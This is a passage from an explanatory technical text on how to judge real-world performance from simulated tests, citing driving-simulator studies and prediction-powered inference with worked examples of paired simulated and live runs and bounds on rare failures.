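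Real tests are expensive, so some researchers compare several simulators instead. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call such simulators digital siblings. They generated 10,260 test roads for two general-purpose simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, and grouped the roads by features such as the number and sharpness of their bends. For each group, they multiplied the two simulators' failure rates, so the combined rate was zero if no run failed in one simulator, even if every run failed in the other.

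The researchers then compared these combined rates with failure rates in the digital twin of a model car. The correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.71 across six versions of the driving software, and for four of them it was higher than for either simulator alone. But the twin was itself a simulator, so the study can't show how well the combined rates predict failures of a real car.

Rejecting software only when two simulators both report a failure reduces false alarms but makes false passes more likely, because a failure that appears in only one simulator is discarded. If each simulator independently misses 20% of defects, this rule misses 36% of them, while a rule that rejects software when either simulator reports a failure misses only 4%. The second rule is therefore better for access control.

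Many failures appear in only one simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On average, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. When the search for failures used two simulators together, the share rose to 70%.

The best pair of simulators depended on the driving system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures found for one system also occurred in the third simulator, compared with only 25% for another. The study treats a failure in all three simulators as a true defect in the driving system, but did not test this assumption on a physical car.

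#### Agreement on passes and on failures

Two simulators that pass most scenarios will often agree by chance, just as two accurate models will. If each passes 90% of scenarios and their verdicts are independent, they still agree on 82%.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for the Autoware driving system and 62.3% for FrenetiX. But both simulators recorded a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. These figures imply that when at least one simulator recorded a failure, the other did too at most about 7% of the time.

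In the Autoware tests, the simple simulator gave the driving system the exact positions of obstacles, while the detailed one made it detect them with simulated sensors. The simple simulator therefore could not show when the system would fail to detect an obstacle. In tests where another car cut into the lane, a search with the simple simulator ran about 610 scenarios per attempt and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search with the detailed simulator ran about 320 scenarios and found 129 failures.

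The researchers trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, so that they had to run only the remaining scenarios in the detailed one. This method found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone. But when they took a sample of the scenarios that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed for emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX.

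When simulators give different verdicts on the same scenario, at least one verdict may be wrong, so the difference is worth investigating. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both simulators may leave out the same thing. If agents build two simulators from the same documentation, both would probably lack any side effect that the documentation doesn't mention. A team can learn about such gaps only from the live service.

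### Correcting a simulated score with paired runs

Agreement rates between simulated and real driving don't apply directly to software services, which have no physics to simulate. But a team can use a fairly small number of live runs to measure how much its own simulated results differ from real ones, and correct its simulated score accordingly.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots, with simulated runs as the predictions and physical trials as the measurements. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then

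estimated real pass rate = simulated pass rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a program passes 92% of 10,000 simulated runs. The team also runs another 200 randomly chosen scenarios both in simulation and on the live service.

| Paired runs | Passes live | Fails live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 166 | 18 | 184 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 14 | 16 |
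| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Of the 200 pairs, 18 passed in simulation but failed in reality, and two had the opposite result. The average difference between the real and simulated results is (2 − 18)/200, or −0.08, so subtracting 8 percentage points from the simulated pass rate of 92% gives an estimated real pass rate of 84%.

The live runs alone would also give an estimate of 84% here, because the paired scenarios were as easy in simulation as the other 10,000. But a random sample can be unusually hard. If only 88% of the pairs had passed in simulation and 80% live, the live runs alone would have given 80%. The corrected estimate would still have been 84%, because the simulated pass rate would have shown that the sample was harder than average.

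The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, the paired differences and the simulated pass rate. The differences have a variance of 0.0936 and the simulated results a variance of 0.0736, so the standard error is

√(0.0936/200 + 0.0736/10,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

With the live runs alone, the standard error would be √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 points. To reduce it to 2.2 points without the simulation, the team would need about 283 live runs instead of 200.

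Of the 184 simulated passes in these pairs, 18 (9.8%) were false. The check missed 18 of the 32 real failures, so *m* is about 0.56. With only 32 failures, the true value of *m* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.72.

#### How much the simulation helps

More simulated runs soon stop making the estimate more precise, as the same example shows.

| Simulated runs | Pairs | Standard error, in points |
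|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1.1 |

A team that already has 10,000 simulated runs should therefore spend its remaining budget on pairs.

The simulation improves the estimate only if the paired differences vary less than the live results do. In the example, the differences have a variance of 0.0936 and the live results have a variance of 0.1344. If the simulated and live results had been unrelated, the differences would have had a variance of 0.208 and the standard error would have been 3.2 points, which is larger than the standard error from the live results alone.

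Badithela and colleagues tested two control programs for a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. They used 60 pairs of simulated and real runs, plus up to about 2,100 additional simulated runs. For the first program, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer physical trials. For the second, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

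When the researchers left out one of the second program's four starting positions, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The omitted position was harder than the others in both simulation and reality. The simulator could predict that difference, but not which objects would cause trouble at the three easier positions. Similarly, a twin might correctly predict that refunds fail more often than searches, but not which refunds will fail.

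Random variation lowers the correlation too. To reduce this variation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and reality, and for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. A software team could likewise run each paired scenario several times in simulation and average the results.

The standard error can be misleading when there are few pairs or very few disagreements. Badithela and colleagues therefore use a method whose confidence intervals are valid for any number of pairs.

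#### When the correction is valid

The team must choose the pairs at random from the same kinds of scenarios it used for the large simulation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does this for another robot test by selecting the scenarios for physical trials uniformly at random.

Scenarios that move money or delete data are the easiest to leave out of a comparison with real outcomes. Suppose the simulated pass rate is 92%, and payments make up 10% of the scenarios. The simulation overstates the pass rate by 44 points for payments and by 4 points for the rest, so the overall gap is 8 points. If the team leaves payments out of the comparison, it will subtract only 4 points and report 88% instead of 84%.

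Even careful studies may meet this condition only approximately. Badithela and colleagues took the objects for their additional simulations from an online library because they didn't have thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. They removed objects unlike the real ones, but the two collections could still differ.

The scenarios must also match what customers do, as they must for StrongDM's satisfaction score. The team could therefore start by recreating a random sample of real customer requests in the twin.

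The live results must also be trustworthy. If the same language model judges the simulated and live runs, it may miss the same error in both. The two verdicts then match, so the correction doesn't remove the error. The method corrects faults in the environment, but it can correct faults in the oracle only if the live results come from a better source, such as a bank record or a person who checks what happened.

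A correction is also valid only while the twin, the live service, the simulated user and the builder stay as they were during the paired runs. The team needs new paired runs after a major change to any of them, or after the builder has made many more attempts against the same simulation.

### Rare and severe failures

A small random sample provides little evidence about rare failures. If a program gives a stranger access once in 1,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that 200 live runs will include no such failure.

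When *n* randomly chosen live runs show no failures, a simple rule gives an upper limit for the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 200 live runs without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the live failure rate is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 live runs without a failure. Simulated runs can't replace these, because 30,000 clean runs in a simulation only put a limit on the failure rate in that simulation.

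A team can find severe failures with fewer live runs by concentrating on the scenarios where they are most likely. Stocco and colleagues tested this idea on the 86 simulated passes. They measured each neural network's uncertainty during the simulated lap and selected the 42 laps with above-median uncertainty. These included 21 of the 25 laps that failed on the real track, so about half of the physical tests would have found 84% of the failures.

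Another approach is to choose each live test based on earlier results. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares six ways of doing this for a robot limited to 100 physical trials, in which camera viewpoint, table height and object position vary.

Targeted tests find more failures, but their raw failure rate overstates the rate in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of an access-control program's scenarios remove someone's permissions. The team runs 100 of these scenarios and 100 others live, and sees five severe failures, all in the first group. The raw rate is 2.5%, but weighting each group's rate by its share of all scenarios gives an estimate of 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.25%.

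The team also can't conclude that the other scenarios, which make up 95% of the total, are safe. By the same 3/*n* rule, their failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The team should therefore keep running a random sample of them. The failures that *SimFusion*'s classifier missed are another reason to do so.
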